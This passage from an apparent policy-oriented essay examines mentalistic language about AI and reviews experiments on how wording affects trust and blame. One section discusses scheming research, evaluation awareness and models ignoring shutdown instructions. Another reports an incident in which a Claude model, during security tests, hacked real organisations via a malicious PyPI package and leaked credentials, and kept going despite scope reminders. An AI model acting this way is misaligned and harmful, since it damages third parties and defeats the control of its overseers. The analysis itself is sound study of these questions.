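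As a remedy, McDermott proposed that the programmer rename the loop G0034 and see whether he can still convince anyone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You*, an essay that builds on McDermott's paper, repeats another of his examples, a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind. Renaming STATE-OF-MIND as G1073 shows that all the program holds about happiness is a link between two labels.

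McDermott wrote that a programmer who uses such a name is begging the question "until proven innocent". That puts the burden of proof on the programmer but leaves open that a program could meet it. A benefits director can apply the same test by reading "understands documents" as "does G0034 to documents". She then has to ask what G0034 is and how often it fails.

A modern neural network has unlabelled weights rather than a loop called UNDERSTAND, but Mitchell finds wishful mnemonics in the names of the tests researchers run on it, such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When models beat the human scores on such tests, headlines announced that computers had outdone people at understanding language. But each test covered only a narrow version of the skill in its name, and a model could often score well by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions. Mitchell answers the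 defence that these words are only shorthand among experts by arguing that the public and the press don't know the shorthand, and that it can shape how experts themselves think.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, explain why mental terms are hard to remove. Someone coins a technical term such as "reading comprehension" or "curiosity", and its everyday meaning implies claims that nobody has argued for. Once other researchers adopt the term, later writers must either use it or rename it, and both choices confuse readers. They add that a field can conceal a lack of progress by letting a term come to mean something easier. Their example is "language understanding", which was once a grand challenge and now means accurate predictions on particular datasets.

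They also argue that policymakers came away misinformed about how easy it is to build ethical requirements into software, because researchers gave legal names such as "disparate impact" to simple equations about a model's statistics. The two researchers know the field closely and admit to the same habits, but they are reporting an observation and did not measure what policymakers believed.

### Losing control of the connotations

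The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wanted to get rid of mental terms for machines altogether. In *On anthropomorphism in science* (1985), he granted that one can always find some analogy between a person and a thing, but held that the differences are always far greater. He argued that anyone who describes a thing in human terms can't control which human connotations come with them, and that because most of these don't fit, the description misleads more than it helps. He thought "Can machines think?" was about as relevant as "Can submarines swim?"

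Black's account of metaphor supports Dijkstra's premise about control, since readers supply the connotations from common opinion. Dijkstra only asserts his other premise, that the differences always outweigh the similarities, and a comparison that is wrong in many ways can still be right about the one thing a buyer needs to know.

In his talk *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, Dijkstra said that a frightening computer becomes less frightening when it imitates something familiar, even though one would expect people to feel threatened by "giant brains". He was guessing about psychology, but if he was right, mental terms reassure people even when they sound alarming. He also warned against judging programs as people judge ordinary tools. Someone who tries a hammer on the smallest and largest nails can assume that it works on those in between, but nobody can assume this of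 a program, because changing a single bit of its code can change its behaviour completely.

Luciano Floridi and Anna Christina Nobre (2024), a philosopher and a neuroscientist, trace the problem to borrowing between disciplines. Young fields take technical terms from neighbouring ones. AI took its terms from psychology and brain science, which took "information processing" and similar terms from computing, so each side now describes its subject in the other's terms. Floridi and Nobre expect the confusion to lessen, because technical words tend to lose misleading associations as knowledge improves. Dijkstra complained of the same two-way borrowing in 1985, which suggests that this happens slowly.

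AI researchers commonly use mental terms for their systems. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* examined 90 abstracts about language models from a leading 2022 conference and found anthropomorphic terms in 36. Its standard was strict, counting even statements that a model "solves" a problem, which few readers would take as a claim about a mind. Critics outside computer science still object to such terms. In medicine, Fraser (2026) argues in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* for more specific terms, on the grounds that the software is unaware of what it is doing or why.

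### What a system must do to "know" something

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) makes a narrower case. A bare language model takes in text and returns probabilities for the next token. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it returns a likely continuation, such as "Neil Armstrong". That answer is also true, but the model computes only how likely it is. Shanahan illustrates the difference with a nursery rhyme. A model can represent that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle, twinkle, little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

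A chatbot is a larger system built around the model, and because it behaves, one can sensibly ask whether it has beliefs. Shanahan answered no for a simple chatbot, because it cannot check its words against the world, for example by looking in a pot when someone asks whether it is full of water.

Readers took Shanahan to be saying that language models are "just" next-token predictors and could never believe anything. He rejected that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). He was asking when it is appropriate to use a word like "belief", which he thinks needs fewer caveats as a system gains vision, then the ability to fetch web pages and run code, and finally a body. By this standard, the word fits an AI agent that runs a program, reads the error message and changes its approach better than it fit the chatbots of 2022.

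Shanahan also offers a practical way to tell harmless mental terms from harmful ones. Saying that a watch "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed is harmless because nobody then expects the watch to correct itself. But the benefits director who hears "it learns" and reassigns the staff who check for errors is, in effect, relying on the system to correct its own.

### Judging the words by their predictions

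The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought people should judge mental terms by how well they predict behaviour. One can predict what a chess computer will do from its physics, from its program, or from the beliefs and goals it ought to have. Dennett called the third method the intentional stance, which means treating a thing as a rational agent. It is often the only practical choice. An opponent can't track the transistors and probably hasn't read the code, but she can predict the computer's next move if she assumes that it wants to win and has noticed her undefended queen. On Dennett's view, a system whose behaviour people can reliably predict in this way has beliefs, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

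In 1979 John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organisers, gave a similar rule that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Mitchell objects to a remark by AlphaGo's lead researcher that the Go-playing program "thought it would win" only towards the end of a game. McCarthy's rule would allow the remark, because AlphaGo contained a network that estimated its chance of winning from each position, and the remark conveys something true about that estimate. The rule would not allow another remark she objects to, an IBM executive's boast that the Watson system could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. A person who has read a medical text can usually explain it and apply it to a patient, and the boast gave hospitals no reason to expect that of Watson.

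Dennett's intentional stance predicts what a competent agent would do, but an official judging risk also needs to know when a system will be incompetent. Dennett accepted that when a thing malfunctions, people have to look to its design. The intentional stance should therefore help most with a system that skilfully pursues the wrong aim, and least with one that makes odd mistakes.

Critics of mental terms often call language models "autocomplete", which is also a metaphor. It compares the model to the phone feature that suggests the next word. The comparison is accurate about the form of the output, since both produce likely continuations, but someone who takes it seriously will also expect the model to be bad at tasks that require many correct steps in a row. That expectation is now badly wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists recent results that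 include a gold-medal performance in the finals of an international programming contest, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, made with AI's help, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in the proof-checking language Lean. Formal verification means that a computer program has checked every step, so any mistake in the argument would have shown up. An official who thinks of a model as autocomplete will underestimate what it could do to a computer network.

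The neurobiologist Gilestro describes a "mimicry trap," in which people assume that something can't be intelligent and so dismiss its performance as imitation, even when that performance would normally count as evidence of intelligence. He finds this pattern in the eighteenth-century reception of the Black poet Phillis Wheatley, in research on animals, and in debates about language models. The comparison is a useful warning, although ELIZA really was imitating, and people were right to discount what it did. Critics can guard against the trap by naming in advance a performance that would change their minds, which McDermott's test encourages them to do and the objection "it's only autocomplete" does not.

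### The quarrel over "scheming"

Some safety researchers study whether models scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare this work to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Trainers were excited when a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The excitement ended after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted every sign that his own chimpanzee, Nim, produced. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs asking for an orange, and his trainers had been cueing him without realising it.

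Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and worry about this research's influence on policy. They object that its mental terms often imply more than the experiments showed. One paper reported that models "often know when they are being evaluated". The experimenters showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test, and the models did better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

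They also think that part of the alarm comes from frightening stories. In several experiments, a model receives two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down, and sometimes follows the one the researchers hoped it would drop. The behaviour would be formally the same if the instructions concerned which of two desserts to recommend, but nobody would call that a threat to humanity.

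Defenders of the research accept much of the criticism about missing controls but not the criticism of the language. They argue that deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something one doesn't believe oneself, so researchers can't state the hypothesis that a model is deceptive without referring to beliefs. Summerfield and colleagues partly agree, accepting the word "deception" where an experiment shows that the model kept an accurate representation of the facts while giving false information.

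The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from the idea that a model plays roles. Summerfield and colleagues compare it to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster reveals nothing about how he behaves offstage. Defenders answer that users of a commercial model nearly always meet the same character, the helpful assistant, so people need to predict that character's beliefs and goals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) favours the language of role play as a compromise, because it lets people describe human-like dialogue without ascribing an inner self to the system. For risk, the defenders have the stronger argument, because a bank loses the same money whether or not the model that stole it was playing a role.

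Events in 2026 tested another argument by Summerfield and colleagues, that a model that causes harm by following instructions is much less worrying than one with malign goals of its own, because people can tell a compliant model what to do.

### A model that "believed" it was in a simulation

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In each test, the model was told to find hidden text by hacking a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's live database.

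In July, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude had apparently believed its targets were part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It now blamed "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified its actions, and "recklessness", a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

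The mental term "believed" had therefore made the incidents look less serious, because "It believed it was in a simulation" works as an excuse, just as it would for a person. The statement also implied that Mythos 5 would hold back if it had better evidence that its surroundings were real. The researchers tested this by rerunning the model from points in the original record, with edits to what it saw.

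| What the researchers changed | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Showed it each piece of evidence separately, without the history | Judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, though it had clearly said so at only about 1% of its steps during the incident |
| Added signs that the target was real, just before it committed to the upload | Said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before |
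| Stated outright that the target was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route |
| Added a reminder to stay within the task's scope | Stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came last, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier |

The second row counts against the July explanation. If a false belief alone had driven the attack, weakening that belief should have reduced it. The third row shows that whether the target was real did matter once the evidence was beyond doubt.

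Defenders of mental terms can claim this as a success. The researchers treated the model as something with beliefs and aims, derived predictions, and rejected a hypothesis that failed. They would hardly have thought of these experiments if they had treated the model as autocomplete. The work also does fairly well on McDermott's test. If Anthropic had written "G0034" instead of "biased reasoning", the gap between 79% and 1% would remain and would still worry a buyer.

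The critics can point to the last row. The model obeyed an instruction less often after a few more turns of its own activity, which Anthropic calls a "momentum effect". Anthropic suspects this effect contributed to the biased reasoning, so part of the explanation doesn't need a mental term. "Recklessness" also suggests more than Anthropic showed. Lawyers often use the word for someone who knows of a risk and ignores it, and Anthropic says its evidence about what the model internally represented was weak. A reader who focuses on the model's character may also forget the configuration mistake. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

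Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, so these were failures of a model doing what it was told, the kind that Summerfield and colleagues find less worrying. The model still damaged real systems, and telling it to stay in scope worked less than half the time once three turns had passed.

### What a 97% score leaves out

*Humanity's First Exam* is about the slips AI models make on questions that are easy for people. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 of these questions, such as how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers put every question to 18 models six times. Besides ordinary accuracy, they calculated how often a model would get a whole family right if it had to answer each of the four questions correctly four times in a row.

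Suppose a model answers three questions in a family correctly on all six tries and answers the fourth correctly on five of six. It has answered 23 of 24 correctly, or 96%. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six tries at the fourth question, and 5 of them avoid the wrong answer. The model's score for the family is therefore 5/15, or 33%.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one of the leading models failed a family, it usually missed only one of the four questions, and failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others. The models mostly had the ability but didn't apply it every time. As in Dijkstra's point about the hammer, a buyer who has seen a model count the mugs in two pictures can't assume that it will count them in a third, but saying that the model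 "understands the task" encourages that assumption.

The study doesn't show, however, that people are more consistent than the models, because nobody asked the same person the same question repeatedly. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is worse than the best models did on a single try, and only 86 of the 136 originals were solved by all four testers. The researchers had also picked questions that earlier models had got wrong, so these error rates don't carry over to ordinary office work.

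Which figure matters depends on the job. Single-try accuracy is the better guide if the benefits agency's software reads one form per claim and a clerk can correct errors later. But if a payment goes out only when the software has read 16 documents correctly, a small error rate on each document becomes a much larger chance of at least one error per payment.

The study's stronger evidence against mental terms is the kinds of mistakes it found. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. People did best on the visual questions and worst on the logical and mathematical ones, while the models did the reverse. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its score on the stricter measure from 55% to 97.5% for mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% for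 visual ones. A director who watches one of these models work through a difficult eligibility rule will naturally trust it to count the signatures on a scanned form, as they reasonably could with a new caseworker, but the signature count is the part that needs checking.

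## Experiments on wording and trust

Mental terms can mislead buyers only if buyers react to them. Several research teams have tested whether members of the public do, by varying how they described an AI system and comparing how much people trusted it or what they expected of it. Human-like wording usually made little or no measurable difference. Renaming the whole system, for example from "artificial intelligence" to "computer program", made a larger difference.

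### The same articles in two wordings

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whole texts like those a person might find online. They took three published articles about large language models and three about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. They cut each set down to a packet of seven or eight pages and edited it into two versions with the same content. The human-like version used verbs that normally belong to people and made the system the actor. The plain version used duller verbs and presented the system as a tool that people use. For example, the human-like version of one packet included the statement that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version had "the mechanisms behind them". Recommendation systems were "smart engines" in one version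 and "complex sets of algorithms" in the other.

Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans with no computing background through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person answered a survey, read one randomly assigned packet of articles, and answered a second survey. The researchers excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine questions about the articles correctly. That left 815 people, but 97 had read a fifth packet about the dangers of AI, so the comparison of wordings includes only the other 718.

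The surveys' 13 measures covered whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it would replace doctors, teachers and other experts, how much safety testing can achieve, whether AI is good for society, and who is responsible when it causes harm. For each measure, the researchers compared how much each group's average changed between the two surveys.

### Evidence for no effect

An ordinary significance test can't show that wording has no effect. If the result isn't significant, there may be no effect, or the study may have been too small to find one. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is a ratio that compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

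Bayes factor = probability of the data if wording has an effect ÷ probability of the data if it has none.

A Bayes factor above 1 favours an effect, and one below 1 favours no effect. When the evidence favours no effect, researchers usually invert the ratio so that they can report a number above 1. Hou and colleagues count a factor above 3 as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong, and treat anything between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

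On whether AI is good for society, the Bayes factor was 8.21 in favour of no effect. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the probability of no effect at about 89%. Someone who had thought an effect four times as likely as none should now favour no effect by about 2 to 1.

When the researchers pooled the two technologies, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect, with factors from 3.82 to 9.17. The exception was whether AI would come to teach children as well as human teachers do, where the factor of 1.78 also leaned towards no effect but was inconclusive. The table shows the three measures that used five-point scales, with the changes for each wording averaged over both technologies.

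| Measure | Change, human-like wording | Change, plain wording | Bayes factor for no effect of wording | Change, packet on dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.52 | −0.55 | 7.14 | −0.14 |
| Safety testing works | +0.17 | +0.20 | 7.96 | −0.32 |
| AI is good for society | +0.12 | +0.09 | 8.21 | −0.40 |

Results for the two wordings differ by about 0.03 of a point. Worry about losing control fell in both groups, probably because the second survey asked whether people agreed with different and mostly more extreme statements, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off.

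These Bayes factors depend on how large an effect is assumed. Hou and colleagues assumed that, if wording mattered, its effects would spread around zero with a standard deviation of one-eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. That is a big shift to expect from a change of verbs. They also reran the analysis for each technology with a spread half as wide. The number of measures with a Bayes factor above 3 in favour of no effect then fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. No measure showed clear evidence of an effect, and Hou and colleagues described the results as generally consistent. But the experiment is good evidence against a shift of half a point and much weaker evidence against a shift of a tenth of a point.

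It also leaves brain terms untested. The editing rules covered verbs and who was acting, and both groups who read about language models had to answer a question about which kind of "neural network" these models use. The same quiz included a description of a new model's "in-depth reasoning process", so even readers of the plain version saw some mental language.

### The packet that changed people's views

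The fifth packet combined excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about the technology, and an Anthropic report on experiments in which a model used blackmail. Its readers came to see AI as worse for society (a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change) and became less confident in safety testing (a Bayes factor of 36.87).

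Both figures compare the same 97 people before and after reading, without a control group. That weakens the result on safety testing, because the two surveys asked different questions about it. But the other four groups answered the same two sets of questions, and their confidence in testing rose slightly. Relative to those groups, the packet on dangers lowered both confidence in testing and the view of AI's effect on society by about half a point.

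Reading a text in one sitting can therefore shift these measures, so the survey can detect some effects, though it may not be sensitive enough to detect the effect of a change as subtle as different verbs. The subject of the packet also mattered. Agreement that humans may lose control fell by 0.72 points among people who read about recommendation systems and by 0.35 among those who read about language models, although both groups answered the same questions. That difference of 0.37 points is about twelve times the difference between the wordings.

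The experiment also tested whether people pick up human-like language from what they read. Before and after reading the packet, participants described a picture of someone chatting with a chatbot, and a language model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. The paper reports "strong evidence" that the packet on dangers raised this count, with a Bayes factor of 2.671. By the paper's own cut-offs, that value is inconclusive, and the appendix tables of Bayes factors don't include it. The pooled comparison of the two wordings is also just short of conclusive, at 2.893 in favour of no difference. Only the language-model packets gave a clear result, with a factor of 17.964 in favour of no difference. These results give little reason to think that people who read a single article with human-like wording start to write the same way.

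### Choosing between two products

Inie and colleagues had people choose between products instead of rating them. Their 954 participants, mostly from South Africa and the UK, compared eight pairs of invented products, such as two drones or two legal research tools, each with a sales pitch of under 80 words. The researchers randomly assigned a human-like pitch to one product in each pair and a plainer pitch to the other. Participants then said which product they would trust for their own use, which would give its users better output, or both.

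Participants chose the product with the human-like pitch in 2,544 of 4,985 decisions about their own use (51.0%) and in 50.9% of decisions about output. Neither figure is reliably different from half. If each decision counts as a separate observation, the true share for personal use lies between about 49.6% and 52.4%. This range is approximate because each person made eight decisions.

The researchers ran the survey twice and tested each of their four classes of human-like words. The table shows how often respondents chose the human-like pitch when deciding about personal use.

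| Class of words | Example | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system as a knower | It "understands your dining preferences" | 56.5% | 49.8% |
| The system as an agent | It "monitors" and "picks" | 47.3% | 55.0% |
| The system as an organism | It has "digital neurons" | 47.6% | 49.2% |
| The system as a conversational partner | It "tells you" things | 51.6% | 51.1% |

In the first study, words like "understands" and "remembers" appeared to raise trust, but the researchers used them only for four products, which recommended restaurants, picked investments, planned budgets and answered emails. In the second study, they used these words for language tutors, study chatbots and shopping apps instead, and the words had no effect. They described the original four products with words that present the AI as an agent, and people again preferred the human-like pitches. Perhaps human-like language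 of any kind suits a personal assistant. The result may also be due to chance, since the preference in the second study disappeared when people judged which product would give better output (49.9%).

Brain terms had no clear overall effect on which products people chose. Over both studies, people chose the product described in brain terms in 601 of 1,243 decisions about personal use (48.4%), a lean towards the plain wording too small to distinguish from an even split. One product, a system called Judy that informs juries, did worse with brain terms. In the first study, 60 people chose it when the pitch described it as having a brain and neurons, and 89 chose it when the pitch described a processor and algorithms. Its competitor JurisDecide did slightly better with brain terms than without. A study with 16 products will produce a few results like Judy's by chance, so vendors can't learn much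 from this one.

The choice format probably made the effect of wording harder to detect. When two products differ in what they do, people choose mainly on that. In the first study, 258 of 320 participants trusted a meal-planning app over a clothes-restocking service, and the total barely changed when the human-like pitch was switched from one product to the other. Participants who explained their choice often said they had picked the product that would do less damage if it failed. Wording could change the choice only for people who were nearly undecided. Asking participants to rate one product at a time, as a buyer considering a single bid might, avoids this problem.

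### Changing the name of the system

Descriptions can vary in their nouns as well as in their use of human-like verbs. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) varied only the noun in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*. In their first study, 397 people, most of them British, each saw one of ten labels, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "robot", "computer program" and "sophisticated statistical model". They rated the thing it named with no other information about it.

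The label accounted for 44% of the variation between people in how familiar the system seemed, 36% in how tangible, 18% in how capable, 14% each in how controllable and how human-like, and 11% in how complex. These effects are much larger than the half a percent that Sopory and Dillard found for metaphors. People thought "artificial intelligence" more capable than an "automated system" or an "algorithm", and less controllable than a "computer program".

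The same participants then judged how well the system would do 13 tasks compared with a human, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The label made no significant difference. The largest gap between "artificial intelligence" and any other label was 0.14 on a five-point scale, while the gap between the best- and worst-rated tasks was about 1.8. Langer and colleagues suspect that comparing the system with a human reduced the differences between labels, because any label then just means "not a human". That's possible, but buyers often have to compare software with the staff who do the job now.

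In the second study, 622 people read a short story in which a system with one of six labels, or a human manager, made a decision about an employee called Chris. In one version it assigned him a machine part to check, and in the other it rated his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. On a seven-point scale, the labels produced these ranges of average ratings:

| Task | Trust | Fairness |
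|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work | 4.60 to 5.28 | 5.56 to 5.91 |
| Rating an employee's performance | 2.48 to 3.67 | 3.00 to 4.05 |

For the performance review, where people disliked the idea of an automated decision, changing the label shifted average trust by more than a point. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for the review but the worst for assigning work, so no label is the safe choice for every task. People also trusted "artificial intelligence" less than "algorithm" or "robot", even though it was among the labels that had suggested the most capability in the first study. A label that suggests capability therefore doesn't necessarily earn trust, at least when the system is judging someone's work. A longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just showed no effect of the label.

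The choice of noun could change a study's conclusion. Langer and colleagues took their scenario from an earlier experiment by Min Kyung Lee, which found no significant difference in trust whether an algorithm or a manager assigned work. They got the same result when they called the system a "robot" or a "computer program", but people trusted the manager significantly more when they used the other four labels, including Lee's own "algorithm".

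The labels aren't synonyms, so these effects are not pure framing effects. Someone told only that "a robot" reviewed Chris's calls will reasonably imagine a different machine from someone told that "a statistical model" did. Langer and colleagues expect the label to matter less once people also learn how accurate the system was in testing, though they didn't try this. Their study therefore applies best when people know little about the system beyond its label, as when they read a headline or an item on a meeting agenda.

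Adjectives may have similarly limited effects. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then assessed their reactions to scenarios about AI in cars. The adjective did not significantly change people's judgments of the scenarios, but readers of the "trustworthy" version expected the technology to be easier to use and credited it with more goodwill, a human quality that "reliable" doesn't suggest.

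### When people can check the metaphor

All of these participants judged systems they had never used. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues gave 260 people a metaphor for a chat assistant and then had them work with it. Some metaphors, such as a toddler, suggested low competence, and others suggested high competence. Human operators secretly played the assistant without knowing which metaphor each participant had seen, so its behaviour didn't depend on the metaphor.

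People who had used an AI assistant rated it more highly and were more willing to keep it if the metaphor used to describe it had set low expectations. In a separate study of people who had not yet tried the assistant, metaphors that suggested competence made it more attractive. A metaphor that attracts customers can therefore also make them less willing to keep the product once they have used it. For a benefits agency, an impressive metaphor would do the most harm if the agency bought a system without a trial. If the agency first tested the system on old claims, the metaphor might count against the vendor.

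Khadpe and colleagues used metaphors that directly describe how capable the assistant is. "Like a toddler" is close to a claim about performance, unlike "learns" or "neural." This difference probably explains much of why they found an effect when studies of scattered mental terms mostly did not.

### The metaphors people choose for themselves

People also have their own metaphors for AI. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain their answer. They collected about 1,000 answers in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and kept 11,790 metaphors after removing those that seemed to be written by ChatGPT. Software grouped most of the answers by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief.

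They also scored each answer for how human it made AI sound. A language model estimated whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of "AI". In "AI is a teacher", for example, "he" is more likely than "it", so the sentence counts as human-like. Over the period, the human-likeness of the metaphors rose by 34% and their warmth by 41%.

The metaphors and these scores together accounted for 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18% of the variation in their willingness to adopt it. Among the common metaphors, "god", "brain" and "thief" were the best predictors, and "thief" was associated with less trust. Participants chose their own metaphors, so the survey can't show whether a metaphor changes trust. People who already distrust AI may call it a thief for that reason, and someone who uses a chatbot daily may both trust it and think of it as a brain. The result therefore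 doesn't necessarily contradict Inie and colleagues, who found that brain terms won no extra trust. The survey does show that a metaphor is a good clue to a person's attitude, so an official who calls a product "the brain of the operation" has probably revealed something about her confidence in it.

### Human-like design and perceived risk

Critics of human-like wording often cite research on human-like design, where effects on trust are better established. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* measured perceived risk directly, which few of the wording studies did. In that experiment, 1,256 people, over 90% of them from the US, asked a chatbot how to invest their savings and then rated how risky it would be to follow its advice.

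The researchers randomly varied three features of the chatbot, making eight versions: its image (a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer), its name ("David" or a code number), and its writing style (friendly or machine-like). The friendly style raised people's ratings of how human-like the chatbot was by 0.29 on a seven-point scale. The photograph raised them by 0.20, and the name had practically no effect. Differences between the eight versions explained only 1.6% of the variation in those ratings. The study also measured trust in the chatbot's competence and trust in its goodwill, and neither differed significantly between the versions.

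What did go with trust was how human-like each person found the chatbot, whichever version they had used. The regression results make it possible to follow the link to risk in steps:

1. For each extra point of perceived human-likeness, trust in the chatbot's competence was 0.218 points higher.
2. For each extra point of that trust, perceived risk was 0.320 points lower.
3. Through trust in competence, then, a point of human-likeness went with 0.218 × 0.320 = 0.070 points less risk.
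4. Between people with equal trust in its competence, a point of human-likeness went with 0.154 points more risk.
5. The net result was 0.154 − 0.070 = 0.084 points more risk.

The paper's summary, that anthropomorphism reduces perceived risk by increasing trust, describes only the third step. Overall, people who found the chatbot more human-like thought its advice slightly riskier. The direct link in the fourth step is less certain than the other two links because it was not significant in a second kind of analysis.

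These steps also don't establish causation. People were randomly assigned to a chatbot, but how human-like they found it was not randomized, and someone who is generally well disposed towards AI might rate it highly for both human-likeness and competence. Even if the path through trust is causal, the friendly style would lower perceived risk by only about 0.29 × 0.070, or 0.02 points on a seven-point scale. This result weakly supports the claim that human-like design makes people complacent, but it doesn't support the same claim about human-like descriptions.

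### Why the results differ

The largest effects came from the studies that gave people the least information. Participants in the first study by Langer and colleagues saw only a label, while readers in Hou and colleagues' experiment had seven or eight pages of facts that stayed the same when the verbs changed. A regulator's file is more like the second case, but a minister who sees one line of a summary is in much the same position as someone rating a label alone.

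Results also depend on the question asked. Labels changed what people imagined a system to be like, and sometimes how much they trusted it. The two questions closest to reliability were which product would give better output and how well a system would do a task compared with a human. Wording made no reliable difference overall to either answer. This matters for risk judgments because it suggests people can form different pictures of a system and still expect about the same performance from it. However, no study collected numerical estimates, such as how many claims in a thousand the software would get wrong. All the studies also compared group averages, which can hide opposite reactions.

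Nearly all the wording experiments measured the effect of a single short exposure on people who had already been heavily exposed elsewhere. In Hou and colleagues' sample, 89% had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and 41% used AI systems frequently or very frequently. An hour of plain wording can hardly undo years of reading that AI learns and thinks, so these experiments would miss an effect that builds up slowly. Cheng and colleagues recorded a 34% rise in human-like metaphors, which fits such an effect, but over those months chatbots also changed a lot and many people tried one for the first time. Testing the idea would require an experiment in which people read differently worded news for months.

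These participants differ most from the people who regulate or buy AI in their expertise. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone with a computing degree or an AI course. Inie and colleagues included some people who could write code, and they chose the human-like pitch for their own use 48% of the time, about as often as everyone else. In the investment experiment, by contrast, self-rated knowledge of finance made a clear difference. Among people who rated their knowledge as low, finding the chatbot human-like was linked to lower perceived risk through trust in its competence, and there was no reliable link to higher perceived risk. Among those who rated it as high, a direct link to higher perceived risk (0.161 points) outweighed the weaker link through trust (0.060 points). If that pattern holds outside finance, a human-like system could reassure an agency's newest caseworkers and make its most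 experienced ones more wary.

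## Experiments on wording and blame

Describing an AI system as having a mind seems to make people blame it more when it fails, though usually not by much. It is less clear whether this reduces blame for the company behind it, which is what critics of mental terms fear most.

### Who disappears when "the AI decided"

Brookings argues that a phrase such as "AI makes a decision" blurs two events, the system producing an output and someone deciding to use it. People also chose the training data, the objective, the threshold and the setting. Suppose the benefits agency's software gives each claim a suspicion score, and a manager lowers the score at which payments stop from 80 to 60. More honest families will lose their money even though the model hasn't changed, and telling them "The AI stopped your payments" leaves out the manager's decision.

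Organisations do blame algorithms for their decisions. In 2020, Stanford Medical Center gave early COVID-19 vaccine doses to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, while some administrators and remote workers were on the list. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) recounts that the hospital's leaders blamed "very complex algorithms" and that some of the protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks". The leaders still had to apologise, so not all the blame fell on the algorithm.

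If Brookings is right, describing a system as the decision-maker should increase blame on the machine and reduce blame on the people involved. An experiment that measures only blame on the machine therefore tests half of the argument.

There is good evidence that grammar affects blame in ordinary accidents. Fausey and Boroditsky, in *How much for a transitive?*, had people judge accidents described with different wording. In one story from this line of research, a Mrs Smith reaches for a napkin, and either "she toppled the candle" or "the candle toppled". Readers of the first version blamed her more and thought she should pay a larger fine. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect*, confirmed the result in English. In Croatian, they found a smaller effect on blame and none on the fine. Unlike "the candle toppled", however,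 "the AI decided" gives readers something else to blame.

### Credit and blame for a picture

In 2018, Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, after telling the public that an AI had created it. All the money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that selected, printed and marketed the image. Robbie Barrat, a young programmer, got nothing, although Obvious seems to have reused his published code with light changes.

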